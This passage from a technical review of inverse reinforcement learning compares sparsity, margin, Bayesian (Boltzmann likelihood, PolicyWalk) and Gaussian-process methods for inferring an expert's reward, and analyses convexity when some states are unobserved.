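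They also prove that zero is a solution when λ is at or above a critical value. Their formula for this value takes the largest absolute slope of the summed gap at r = 0. If the summed gap has a kink there, several sets of slopes are possible, and the formula uses the set whose largest absolute slope is smallest. In the three-state example it gives 3, as above. To find the sparsest informative reward, they suggest using bisection to find a λ just below the critical value. Each step solves the program, then lowers λ if the optimal value is zero and raises it otherwise.

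The formula can overstate the threshold because the proof compares zero with all rewards, not only feasible ones. For example, if the switch from state 2 succeeds only half the time, only constant rewards are feasible for the expert who always switches. The solution is then zero for every positive λ, but with γ = 0.9 the formula gives a critical value of about 0.34. Bisection avoids this error because it solves the full program. However, the published loop stops only after finding a nonzero solution, so it would run forever for this expert.

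An expert who pursues conflicting subgoals causes a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues divide the record into segments, give each segment its own reward, and impose the inequalities only on the states the expert visited in that segment. They delete the other states from the transition matrices and rescale each row to sum to one. If an action always leads to a deleted state, they treat it as leaving the agent where it is. Each segment then yields an ordinary LP, although its dynamics differ slightly from those of the real environment.

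Their first test used a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. With λ = 2 and r_max = 100, the program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. That number is hard to interpret because adding a constant to every reward changes the cosine similarity but not the optimal policy.

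The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states, which is surprisingly low. The constraints make the expert's policy optimal under any feasible reward, so every state should match. The remaining 6%, about 15 states, are presumably ties, or near-ties decided by the solver's tolerance. The weakness of the summed gap is that it allows such ties, so the LP reduces the QP's problem with ties but doesn't remove it.

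The second test was a 48 × 48 grid in which an agent, "the greedy snake", chases a reward that jumps to a random state whenever the agent collects it. Over 2,022 actions the reward moved 48 times. Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times of these moves, solved one LP per segment, and took the state with the highest estimated reward as the goal. They located every goal correctly and predicted 94% of the actions, in 432 milliseconds in total. This was fast partly because the segments average about 42 steps and therefore involve few states. Finding the goals was also easy, because each segment ends when the snake reaches its reward, so picking the last state of each segment would have found them too. The test shows that the relaxed program gives sensible answers quickly, but in a harder test the program would not be given the times at which the goal changed.

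### Requiring a margin

Requiring the value of the expert's action to exceed that of every alternative by a fixed amount also rules out the zero reward. With the nontrivial inequalities again written as Gr ≥ 0, Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimise ‖r‖₁ subject to Gr ≥ 1. The choice of 1 only sets the scale of the reward, because any reward that satisfies all the inequalities strictly can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1. If no such reward exists, the program has no solution, and the solver reports this.

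Komanduru and Honorio distinguish problems where no nonzero reward is feasible, problems where some are feasible but none satisfies the inequalities strictly, and problems where a strict margin is possible. With state-only rewards, the first group is empty as defined, because constant rewards are always feasible, but it makes sense if "nonzero" means "non-constant". A strict margin is impossible if another action has exactly the same effect as the expert's, as when moving into a wall is equivalent to staying put.

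Minimizing ‖r‖₁ limits the effect of errors in the estimated dynamics, even if the true reward is not sparse. Suppose the observer estimates the transition probabilities from data, and each entry of the resulting G has an error of at most ε. The gaps of a reward r then have an error of at most ε‖r‖₁. Let β be the largest margin that a reward with ‖r‖₁ = 1 can achieve in every state under the true dynamics. If ε < β, dividing that reward by β − ε gives a margin of at least 1 under the estimated dynamics, so the program's solution has ‖r‖₁ of at most 1/(β − ε). Its true gaps are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is non-negative when ε ≤ β/2.

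In tests on random problems with up to seven states and seven actions, Komanduru and Honorio found that their program, given enough samples, made the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics in almost every trial. Ng and Russell's LP did far worse. Ties probably explain much of the difference, since a small error in the transition probabilities can turn a tie into a violation. The tests included only problems in which a strict margin was possible, and they required a lot of data because the number of samples needed grows with 1/β² and β was about 0.0032.

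Replacing ‖r‖₁ with half the sum of squares gives a QP:

minimise ½‖r‖² subject to Gr ≥ 1.

This is Qiao and Beling's program with μ = 0, Σ = I and no bounds on r, but with 1 instead of 0 on the right-hand side of the inequalities. In the original two-state example, the constraint becomes r₁ − r₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is (0.5, −0.5). The expert's policy is now the only optimal one, although the prior mean is still zero. Any other covariance matrix gives the same kind of program, with rᵀΣ⁻¹r in place of ‖r‖².

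The choice of penalty affects whether the solution is unique and whether it is sparse. In the two-state example, (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) all have ‖r‖₁ = 1, so the LP has many solutions and different solvers may return different ones. Convexity alone therefore does not guarantee reproducibility. The QP has a single solution, but it is rarely sparse. Every row of G sums to zero, and the solution is a weighted sum of those rows, so its rewards also sum to zero. In the three-state example, the QP gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), while minimising ‖r‖₁ gives (1, 0, 0).

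Dong softens the margin with slack variables, which allow the solution to miss the target at a price. With one reward weight θ for each feature of a state and action, and one slack ξ ≥ 0 for each rejected action, the program is

minimise ½‖θ‖² + C Σ ξ

subject to the expert's action beating each alternative by at least 1 − ξ.

If ξ is below 1, the expert's action still has the higher value, but by less than the full margin. At ξ = 1 the two actions may tie, and only above 1 can the expert's action be worse. A larger C penalizes shortfalls more heavily. With one weight per state and the margin applied to next-state values, as before, C = 0.1 gives rewards of (0.2, −0.2) in the two-state example. Any C of at least 0.25 achieves the full margin, with rewards of (0.5, −0.5). Dong applies the margin to action values, which multiplies each gap by γ, so at γ = 0.9 the full margin requires rewards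 of about (0.56, −0.56).

Slack also helps with the expert who always switches. Qiao and Beling's QP returns a constant reward for this expert, with no sign that anything is wrong. The soft-margin QP returns a zero reward, but the slack of 1 in both states shows the observer that the program found no preference to explain the behaviour.

### Are these rules priors in disguise?

A Bayesian might reply that Ng and Russell have a prior without calling it one. A Laplacian prior, whose density has a sharp peak at zero, gives an absolute-value penalty, just as a Gaussian prior gives the QP its squared penalty. Ramachandran and Amir make this claim precise in their Theorem 2, which they print without a proof. They claim that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to finding the MAP estimate under Ramachandran and Amir's model with a Laplacian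 prior.

The two-state example casts doubt on the exact equivalence. In the Bayesian model, the probability of an observed action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the action value under the best policy for r and α measures confidence in the expert. The posterior formula treats the normalising factor as a constant, so the log posterior is α times the sum of the Q* values of the observed actions, minus the penalty. With γ = 0.9, one observation of each state and r₁ ≥ r₂, that sum is 19r₁ + r₂. It increases with both rewards, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a weak prior leads to (1, 1), which makes every policy optimal and so doesn't explain the expert's choices. The LP instead gives (1, −1) for any λ below 2.

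In a true Boltzmann likelihood, the normalising factor depends on r, and the likelihood depends on the gap between actions. The LP's objective rises in proportion to that gap, but the log-likelihood levels off, because an expert who is almost certain to choose the better action cannot become much more certain. As the Laplacian prior becomes more concentrated, the MAP estimate shrinks gradually to zero, whereas the LP's answer jumps from (1, −1) to zero when λ passes 2. The MAP estimate also shrinks to zero as α increases, because a tiny gap is enough to explain the same choices if the expert rarely makes mistakes. Theorem 2 correctly identifies the penalty with a Laplacian prior, but the gap term does not come from the likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

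Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by changing the likelihood to suit each algorithm. They make it proportional to exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the data and β is now a scale factor. They then list five earlier algorithms as MAP estimation:

| Algorithm | Measure of fit, f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | The expert's value minus the best achievable value | Uniform |
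| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, with a linear or squared penalty | Gaussian |
| Multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning | The learned policy's advantage over the expert on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between learned and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The log probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

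The table does not include Ng and Russell's LP. Its first row is their separate method for sampled trajectories, which has a uniform prior, not a Laplacian one. If the values are exact, this f is zero for every feasible reward and negative for all others, so with a uniform prior all feasible rewards tie. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, as in the second row, the zero reward scores highest. Maximum margin planning avoids that result through its loss function, which sets the margin by which the expert must outperform each other policy. Choi and Kim's translation leaves out this function, so it no longer rules out the zero reward. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) later proposed a broader framework that they say also covers most earlier algorithms.

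Translating a penalty into a prior shows what the penalty assumes, so an observer can choose a better prior if those assumptions don't fit the task. Using the same λ for every state is like assuming that the rewards are independent, equally variable and probably close to zero. This suits a task with a few large rewards, and Ramachandran and Amir argue that many real problems have negligible rewards in most states. It is a poor fit when every step has a negative reward or neighbouring states have similar rewards.

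But a Bayesian method can also be read as ordinary optimisation. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) choose from the feasible set by minimising a function that expresses prior knowledge, such as distance from an initial guess, and they never form a posterior. This description fits Qiao and Beling's QP as well as a Bayesian one does. Any objective can be turned into a density by exponentiating and normalising it, provided the total is finite, so a method's Bayesian form is little evidence that its user holds the corresponding beliefs.

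The correspondence is only formal in several places. Zhu and colleagues select λ using the expert's policy, but a prior should not depend on the data it is combined with. Komanduru and Honorio justify ‖r‖₁ by its effect on estimation error, which would be a good reason to use it even if the true reward were nonzero everywhere.

The required margin makes more sense as part of the prior than as a likelihood. Suppose that a likelihood gives weight 1 to a policy that wins by at least 1 in every state, and 0 to every other policy. If r₁ − r₂ = 0.5 in the two-state example, no policy wins by that much, so all four have weight 0 and the weights do not form a probability distribution over behaviour. As part of the prior, the margin expresses a belief that the expert is never close to indifferent. The prior is then a Gaussian with the strip where r₁ and r₂ differ by less than 1 removed, and the expert's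 behaviour shows which of the two remaining pieces contains the reward. The MAP estimate is again (0.5, −0.5). In general, though, the shape of the removed region depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so the observer's beliefs about what the expert wants would have to change whenever the environment did.

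## Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

The quadratic program and the margin rules each return one reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead keep the whole posterior over rewards, because behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward, the expert may make mistakes, and the observer seldom sees a choice in every state.

### Three explanations of one policy

In the four-state MDP, a large reward on s₁, s₂ or s₃ could explain the same policy. Suppose that the expert's action always leads to s₁ from the other three states, that the rejected action always leads to s₀, and that γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 on any one of s₁, s₂ or s₃, with zero on the remaining states, then makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, so the hard likelihood gives all three reward functions a weight of 1.

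*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example on a 3 × 3 grid. The expert starts in one corner and heads for a terminal square worth 10, avoiding a square worth −30. After 50 demonstrated steps, the posterior for the terminal square's reward still includes both positive and mildly negative values, because an expert may hurry there either to collect a positive reward or to escape negative rewards elsewhere. In the posterior samples, the terminal reward can be negative only if the other rewards are negative too, and a single reward vector cannot represent this dependence.

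Later authors add practical reasons. In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a single estimate doesn't show the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use the posterior to decide where to ask the expert for the next demonstration, which requires knowing which rewards are still in doubt.

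### The Boltzmann likelihood

With Q* again standing for the action value under the best policy for the candidate reward r, the Boltzmann likelihood of an observed choice is

p(a | s, r) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′.

The number α ≥ 0 is the observer's confidence in the expert. If one action is worth x more than another, the expert is exp(αx) times as likely to choose the better one. These probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them, just as it doesn't change Ng and Russell's inequalities.

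Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of the individual choices to get the probability of the whole record. This assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy, is trying to maximise reward instead of exploring, and errs independently each time. The last assumption can mislead because an expert with a bad habit may repeat the same mistake fifty times, and the model counts this as fifty separate pieces of evidence that the mistaken action was a good one.

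Their posterior formula treats the denominator as a constant, although the denominator depends on r. The formula can therefore favour a reward that contradicts the expert. In the two-state example, with one observation of each state and a flat prior, it gives the reward (1, 0) a weight of exp(19α) and the reward (0.9, 1) a larger weight of exp(19.72α), even though both of the expert's choices are wrong under the second reward. Choi and Kim write out the denominator, as do most later papers. From here on, "Boltzmann likelihood" means the version with the denominator written out.

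Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call the original formula "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They restore the denominator and also put a prior on α, since an observer rarely knows how reliable an expert is. Mandyam and colleagues object to any likelihood built on Q*. They construct a case in which the less likely of two observations has the higher posterior probability, and conclude that such a likelihood may lead to irrational updates. This objection is fair when the formula lacks denominators. When they are included, each candidate reward defines a proper probability distribution over actions, and Bayes' rule works as it does for any statistical model, although the model may still describe real experts poorly.

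### From hard constraints to graded evidence

In the two-state example, the value of moving to state 1 exceeds that of moving to state 2 by γ(r₁ − r₂), whichever state is better. With γ = 0.9, the probability of each observed choice is therefore

1 / (1 + exp(−0.9α(r₁ − r₂))).

The hard likelihood jumps from 0 to 1 at r₁ = r₂, while the Boltzmann likelihood rises smoothly and equals ½ there. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, a reward with r₂ > r₁ loses weight but remains possible.

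With a prior of mean zero and Σ = I, the QP returned zero for both rewards. Under the same prior, if the observer sees one choice in each state, the probability that state 1 is better rises from 50% to about 84% when α = 1, and to about 97% when α = 5.

Graded evidence also depends on how strongly each reward favours the expert's choices. In the four-state example, suppose α = 5, the three rival rewards have equal prior probability, and the expert is observed once in each state. The reward on s₁ then has a posterior probability of about 54% and the other two have 23% each, which gives the observer some reason to favour the first but not enough to discard the others. All three make the expert's policy optimal, but the reward on s₁ makes the expert's choices better by a wider margin in three of the four states.

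Repeated choices now count too, because each one multiplies the likelihood by another factor, and mistakes become informative. Suppose the expert in state 1 stays nine times and switches once. The hard likelihood would leave only the line r₁ = r₂, which has a prior probability of zero. The Boltzmann likelihood is highest where the model predicts staying 90% of the time, which for α = 1 means r₁ − r₂ ≈ 2.4. The single mistake limits how much better state 1 can plausibly be. Without it, the likelihood would keep rising with r₁ − r₂, and only the prior would limit the estimate.

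This posterior can be defined even when some states are unobserved, which leaves gaps in Qiao and Beling's matrix P_π. The Boltzmann likelihood has factors only for the choices the observer saw, and the values of later states come from the best policy for the candidate reward. But Q* involves a maximum over policies, so the observer must solve a forward problem to evaluate it.

The confidence parameter α links this model to the hard one. At α = 0, the expert acts at random and the posterior equals the prior. As α grows, the probability of an observed action tends to 1 if it is the only best action, to 1/K if it ties with K − 1 others, and to 0 if another action is better. The posterior therefore approaches Qiao and Beling's truncated Gaussian if the observer has seen the expert choose without error in every state and the feasible set has a nonempty interior. Ties don't affect this limit because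 they have zero prior probability.

The limit causes more trouble when the expert has made a mistake. With nine stays and one switch, the best-fitting difference is about 2.4/α, which shrinks towards zero as α increases. An observer who overestimates the expert's reliability would conclude that the expert hardly cares which state it is in. More generally, scaling all the rewards scales Q* by the same factor, so the likelihood depends only on the product αr. The observer cannot tell a reliable expert with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences by behaviour alone, so the prior has to set the scale of the rewards.

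### The PolicyWalk sampler

No simple formula describes this posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir represent it with a large number of sampled rewards. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the space of possible answers and spend more time where the posterior is higher. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ and remembers an optimal policy for its current position:

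1. Start at a random grid point r. Find an optimal policy π for it by policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to any better actions.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring grid points, r′, at random.
3. Compute the action values for r′ under the old policy π.
4. If some action now beats the choice of π in any state, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to find an optimal policy for r′. Otherwise keep π.
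5. Multiply the prior by the likelihood at both points. Move to r′ if the product is higher there; if it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. Then return to step 2.

Under the rule in step 5, the share of time the walk spends at each point approaches that point's share of the posterior. The rule uses only a ratio, so the probability of the data cancels. The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir use when they need a single answer.

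Remembering the policy saves work because, for a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards. Raising the reward of one state by δ changes the values by δ times one column of (I − γP_π)⁻¹, a matrix the sampler already has. Step 4 then applies Ng and Russell's inequalities, with the sampler's current policy in place of the expert's. Each policy is optimal on its own cone of rewards, and together the cones fill the reward space. The sampler needs no planning when it moves within a cone. If it crosses a boundary, the best action usually changes in only a few states, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

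Suppose the sampler is at (1, 0) in the two-state example, with δ = 0.1. All four neighbouring points satisfy r₁ ≥ r₂, so the policy stays the same whichever one it proposes. With α = 1, a flat prior and one observation of each state, it accepts a proposed move to (0.9, 0) with a probability of about 95%. It must take more than ten steps that reduce r₁ − r₂ before it needs a new policy.

In a large problem, whether most steps take little computation depends on the grid spacing δ. A cone has up to n(m − 1) boundaries, and the algorithm must replan whenever the random walk crosses one. On a finer grid, a smaller fraction of steps cross a boundary, but halving δ roughly quadruples the number of steps the walk needs to cover a given distance.

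### The fast-mixing theorem

Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 4 concerns how quickly PolicyWalk mixes, meaning how soon its position no longer depends noticeably on where it started. The theorem assumes a uniform prior on the cube where every reward lies between −r_max and r_max. If r_max is of order 1/n, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior after on the order of n² log(1/ε) steps.

The proof uses a result by Applegate and Kannan about walks on a cube. Such walks mix quickly when the logarithm of the density is concave, like a single rounded hill. The theorem's log density, αΣQ*, curves the other way, because Q* is a maximum of linear functions. On a small cube it is nearly flat, however. It stays within

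b = 2αn r_max/(1 − γ)

of a linear function, and Applegate and Kannan's bound tolerates this at the cost of a factor e²ᵇ. If r_max = c/n for some constant c, then b = 2αc/(1 − γ), which does not depend on n.

The proof also requires a bound on the slope of the log density. Ramachandran and Amir divide the largest possible change in the log density by the width of the cube, which doesn't bound the slope. But Q* changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any reward, which gives a bound of the same order in n. The same argument also works with the missing denominators included. The log likelihood then varies by at most 4αγn r_max/(1 − γ) over the cube, so the required value of b is less than twice as large.

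The theorem is weaker than it looks for two reasons. The constant can be enormous. With α = 1, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, b is 20 and the factor e²ᵇ is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The proof also assumes about n observations, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. With k observations, k replaces n in the formula for b, so having 10n observations instead of n raises b from 20 to 200. The bound is a worst case and the sampler may be far faster in practice, but the theorem gives a user little assurance that it will be.

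### Does rescaling make the bound harmless?

Rewards of order 1/n are tiny in a large problem. Ramachandran and Amir argue that this is "not really a restriction", because the observer can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. This is correct for any one reward vector, but the posterior on the small cube is not a scaled-down copy of the posterior on the large one.

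The likelihood depends only on αr, so dividing every reward by n while keeping α fixed has the same effect as keeping the rewards and dividing α by n. This amounts to assuming that the expert is n times less reliable. In the two-state example with α = 5 and r₁ − r₂ = 1, the model predicts that the expert picks the better action 98.9% of the time. If the rewards are divided by 100, as the theorem would require for a problem with a hundred states, the prediction falls to 51.1%. Multiplying the final answer by 100 does not restore the evidence lost from the likelihood.

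The effect grows with the number of states. On the small cube, two actions can differ in value by at most 2γc/((1 − γ)n). For 1,000 states, with α = 1, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, one action can be at most about 1.8% more likely than another. All n observations together can change the log-likelihood by at most a fixed amount, however many unknown rewards the problem has.

The observer can keep the original posterior by multiplying α by n when dividing the rewards by n. But then b is proportional to n, the number of states, so the factor e²ᵇ grows exponentially with n. The theorem therefore guarantees fast mixing only when each choice carries little information, and does not establish how fast PolicyWalk mixes when the evidence is strong.

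On the 3 × 3 grid, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues drew a million samples from PolicyWalk, because successive samples are so similar, and found no significant difference from the posterior that another sampler produced, so the algorithm evidently works on nine states. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replaced PolicyWalk's grid walk with a simpler sampler after finding no benefit from the grid. They reported that the starting point mattered more than anything else. Their best results came from starting at the solution of Ng and Russell's linear program, which sampling improved only slightly. They judged that the chain had run long enough to converge, but the results of a converged chain should not depend on its starting point.

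### The 2007 experiment

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from independent Gaussians. They simulated two imperfect experts. The first learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm, and they let it get close to the optimal policy but not reach it. The second looked slightly too few steps ahead for the task. They gave the experts' trajectories to PolicyWalk, with a uniform prior, and to Ng and Russell's algorithm.

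They measured the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one. The Bayesian method did substantially better on both measures. They also plotted sampled rewards for a 16-state problem beside the rewards that had generated the same trajectory, and the two sets of points looked alike.

The choice of experts makes this test stronger. Neither expert makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes, and the short-sighted one errs systematically, so the method worked acceptably on behaviour that its likelihood does not describe. The comparison of reward distances is less convincing. The true rewards were centred on zero, and an average over a symmetric prior stays close to zero when the data are uninformative, so the distance stays small even if the method has learned nothing. Ng and Russell's program, by contrast, tends to push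 rewards to their bounds. It also needs a complete policy, which a trajectory from an imperfect learner does not provide.

Policy loss is the fairer measure, and a later test using it was less favourable. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared five methods on random MDPs and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. Their own Bayesian sampler, which has the denominator and a prior on α, consistently improved on the demonstrator's policy, but their version of the 2007 method did not on average. They attribute the difference to the older method's restrictive prior, but their version of it also lacked the denominator, which could explain part of the gap. The result is stronger evidence against the original formula than against keeping a distribution over rewards.

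Most Bayesian work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the Boltzmann expert and the posterior over rewards but replaces the grid walk. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses PolicyWalk but guides its moves with gradients. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) fit an approximate distribution to Q* and derive the rewards from it. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) also drop the assumption of a single expert and infer how many reward functions underlie a mixed set of demonstrations.

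## Whether the problem stays convex when some states are unobserved

Demonstrations rarely cover every state, but the constraints of Qiao and Beling's quadratic program contain (I − γP_π)⁻¹ and so require every row of P_π. Whether a repair can keep the problem convex depends on where the missing rows are.

### One missing choice

Suppose an agent can choose L or R at a starting state. L leads to a state u, from which the agent can go to x or y. R leads to a state w, from which it can go only to z. The agent then stays forever in whichever of x, y and z it has reached. The observer knows that the start, u and w carry no reward, and sees the expert choose L but not what the expert does at u.

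Both routes take two steps, so discounting affects them equally and only the final rewards matter. After L, the expert would go on to the better of x and y. L is therefore optimal exactly when

max(r_x, r_y) ≥ r_z.

With rewards listed in the order x, y, z, both (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) satisfy this condition. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1), does not, because it makes z better than either x or y. The feasible reward set is therefore not convex.

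Each way of assigning actions to the unobserved states gives a complete policy, which has its own convex cone of rewards. If the expert would go from an unobserved state u to x, then r_x must be at least as large as r_y and r_z. If the expert would go to y, then r_y must be at least as large as r_x and r_z. The feasible reward set is the union of the two cones, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

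This non-convexity can give the MAP problem two solutions. With μ = (0, 0, 1) and Σ = I, the QP for an expert heading to x returns (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the QP for an expert heading to y returns (0, 0.5, 0.5). Both have an objective of 0.25, so they are equally probable, but they imply different goals for the expert. A small change to the prior mean breaks the tie but can still leave a second local minimum. If μ = (0.01, 0, 1), the best solution has the expert heading to x, but (0.01, 0.5, 0.5) is still a local minimum, and a solver that only takes steps that lower the objective may stop there.

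An observer can find the true MAP estimate by solving one QP for each way of assigning actions to the unobserved states and keeping the solution with the lowest objective. With m actions and k unobserved states, this takes up to mᵏ programs. One of Qiao and Beling's tests left 60 states unobserved, which would mean about 10¹⁸ programs even with only two actions.

The naive repair that Qiao and Beling mention, averaging the transitions over all actions in each unobserved state, needs only one program. In the example, the expert would then go from u to x or y with probability ½ each, and the condition for L becomes

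(r_x + r_y)/2 ≥ r_z.

This is linear, so the problem is a convex QP again. But the condition excludes (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are both consistent with the expert's choice. With μ = (0, 0, 1), the program returns (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which makes all three destinations equally good. This solution has an objective value of ⅓, so it is less probable under the prior than either true MAP estimate. Requiring the averaged behaviour at u to be optimal as well would exclude even more reward vectors, because it would force r_x = r_y.

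Averaging can also admit rewards that it should exclude. If the expert had chosen R, averaging at u would require r_z to be at least the mean of r_x and r_y. The reward (1, 0, 0.6) satisfies this condition, even though going to x would have been better than going to z.

### Gaps that leave the problem convex

If the expert had chosen R, the problem would have stayed convex despite the missing choice at u. R is optimal when r_z ≥ max(r_x, r_y), that is, when r_z ≥ r_x and r_z ≥ r_y. These two linear inequalities define a convex cone. The value of an unobserved choice is a maximum of linear functions of the rewards, and convexity depends on which action leads to that choice. If the rejected action does, the expert's action must do at least as well as every possible continuation, and each one adds a linear constraint. If the expert's action does, only one continuation needs to be good enough,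 so the feasible set is a union of regions and can be nonconvex.

This suggests that the feasible reward set is convex whenever the observed states are closed, meaning that the expert's actions never lead out of them. (States where the agent has no real choice, such as w and z, count as observed.) The value of the expert's policy in closed states is a linear function of the rewards, and the expert is optimal there if no other policy has a higher value. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality, so the feasible set is convex even if the expert's actions in other states are unobserved.

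There is no need to list all the other policies. The observer can add an unknown value v(s) for each state and solve

minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)

subject to v ≥ r + γP_a v for every action a,

with equality for the expert's action in each observed state.

The inequalities force v to be at least the best achievable value in every state. Because the expert never leaves the observed states, the equalities force v to match the value of the expert's policy there. That value cannot exceed the best achievable value, so the two are equal in those states and the expert's choices are optimal. Conversely, if the expert's choices are optimal, the best achievable values satisfy all the constraints. The problem is therefore still a convex QP, with 2n unknowns instead of n.

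In the original two-state example, state 1 is closed under the expert's choice to stay, so the program gives r₁ ≥ r₂ from a trajectory that never leaves state 1, just as it did from the full policy. If the environment is deterministic and the expert follows a fixed policy, the visited states are closed as soon as one of them recurs. An expert who walks to a goal and stays there meets this condition. In a grid where moves sometimes go astray, the observer must have seen the expert's choice in every state the expert could reach, including by stray moves.

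If the observed states are not closed, the extended program is still convex but can be useless. In the example where the expert chose L, the solver can make v(u) large enough to justify that choice under any reward. The program then returns the prior mean (0, 0, 1), under which L is the wrong choice.

### Preference graphs and a Gaussian process

In their fuller answer, Qiao and Beling change how they model the data. They draw a preference graph for each observed state, and none for unobserved states. The graph's nodes are actions in two layers, with the actions they take to be optimal on top and the rest below. An arrow from a top action to a bottom one means the expert strictly prefers the top action, and a two-way link between top actions means the expert considers them equally good.

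In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues show how to build the graphs from messy records. In one state of a futures market, a trader took two actions 30% of the time each and five others between 7% and 11% each. Yang, Qiao and colleagues rank the actions by frequency and put the most frequent in the top layer. The graph does not keep the frequencies, so an action the trader chose 11% of the time is in the same layer as one the trader never chose.

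The rewards now depend on both state and action. For each action, Qiao and Beling model the rewards as a Gaussian process with mean zero, independent of the processes for other actions. They describe each state by a vector of features, such as position and velocity, and use a kernel function to give the covariance between the rewards of any two states. States with similar features are expected to have similar rewards, so the observer can estimate rewards for states that the expert never visited.

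The kernel they intend is almost certainly

k(s, s′) = exp(−½κ‖s − s′‖²) + σ_a²δ(s, s′),

where κ > 0 sets how quickly similarity fades, and δ is 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. They print it without the minus sign, as do Yang and colleagues. With a positive κ, the printed version would make covariance grow with distance, which is impossible beyond a certain point. Take two states one unit apart, with κ = 2 and σ_a² = 0.1. Each reward has a variance of 1.1, but the printed formula gives them a covariance of about 2.72, so the difference between the two rewards would have a variance of −3.2. With the minus sign, the covariance is 0.37 and the variance of the difference is about 1.5. Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, repeat the misprint but add that the covariance is close to one for nearby states and falls as they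 move apart, which confirms the intended sign.

The likelihood replaces hard inequalities with probabilities. Qiao and Beling adapt it from work by Chu and Ghahramani on learning preferences. Suppose that the expert compares two action values after each has picked up independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The probability of preferring action a to action b is then

Φ(z), where z = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / (√2σ),

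and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This is called a probit likelihood. It equals ½ when the two actions are equally good and about 84% when a is better by √2σ. For a two-way link, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−½[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]²), which is highest when the values are equal.

Multiplying the terms treats the comparisons as independent, though they all come from the same choice. If five actions are equally good, each gets a weight of (½)⁴ = 1/16, so the weights add up to 5/16 instead of 1. The model therefore penalises rewards that make several actions nearly equal more heavily than a true probability distribution over choices would.

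Taking the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood gives the function to minimise:

U(r) = ½ Σ r_aᵀK_a⁻¹r_a + ½ Σ [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]² − Σ ln Φ(z).

The first sum is over the actions. In it, r_a contains the rewards for action a in the observed states, and K_a is the covariance matrix of those rewards. The second sum is over the two-way links, and the third is over the strict preferences.

### Why the new problem is convex

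Qiao and Beling state that minimising U is a convex problem and leave the proof to a supplement. Qiao (2012), in *Machine Approaches to Epistemic Learning with Application to Decision Strategy Recognition*, a doctoral dissertation, also reports a proof. The argument is short. As in the QP, the values come from a fixed policy, the one read off the top layers of the graphs. In an observed state,

Q(s, a) = r_a(s) + γP̂_a(s)(I − γP̂_π)⁻¹r_π,

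where r_π lists the rewards for the expert's actions, P̂_a(s) is the row of transition probabilities for action a in state s, and the hats mean that the matrices cover only observed states. Everything except the rewards is known, so Q is linear in them.

The first term of U is then a bowl that curves upward in every direction, and the second is a sum of squares of linear functions. That leaves −ln Φ(z). Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density and h for φ/Φ, its second derivative is

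h(z)[z + h(z)].

This is positive for every z. The integral of −tφ(t) over all t below z is φ(z). In that range −t > −z, so φ(z) > −zΦ(z) and therefore h(z) > −z. Since z is linear in the rewards, the third term is also convex, so the sum has exactly one minimum.

The problem is no longer a QP because −ln Φ is not quadratic. It rises roughly like ½z² when the model is inconsistent with the expert's behaviour and flattens towards zero when the model is consistent with it. The problem also has no constraints. Qiao and Beling use Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a quadratic function to U at the current point and moves towards its minimum.

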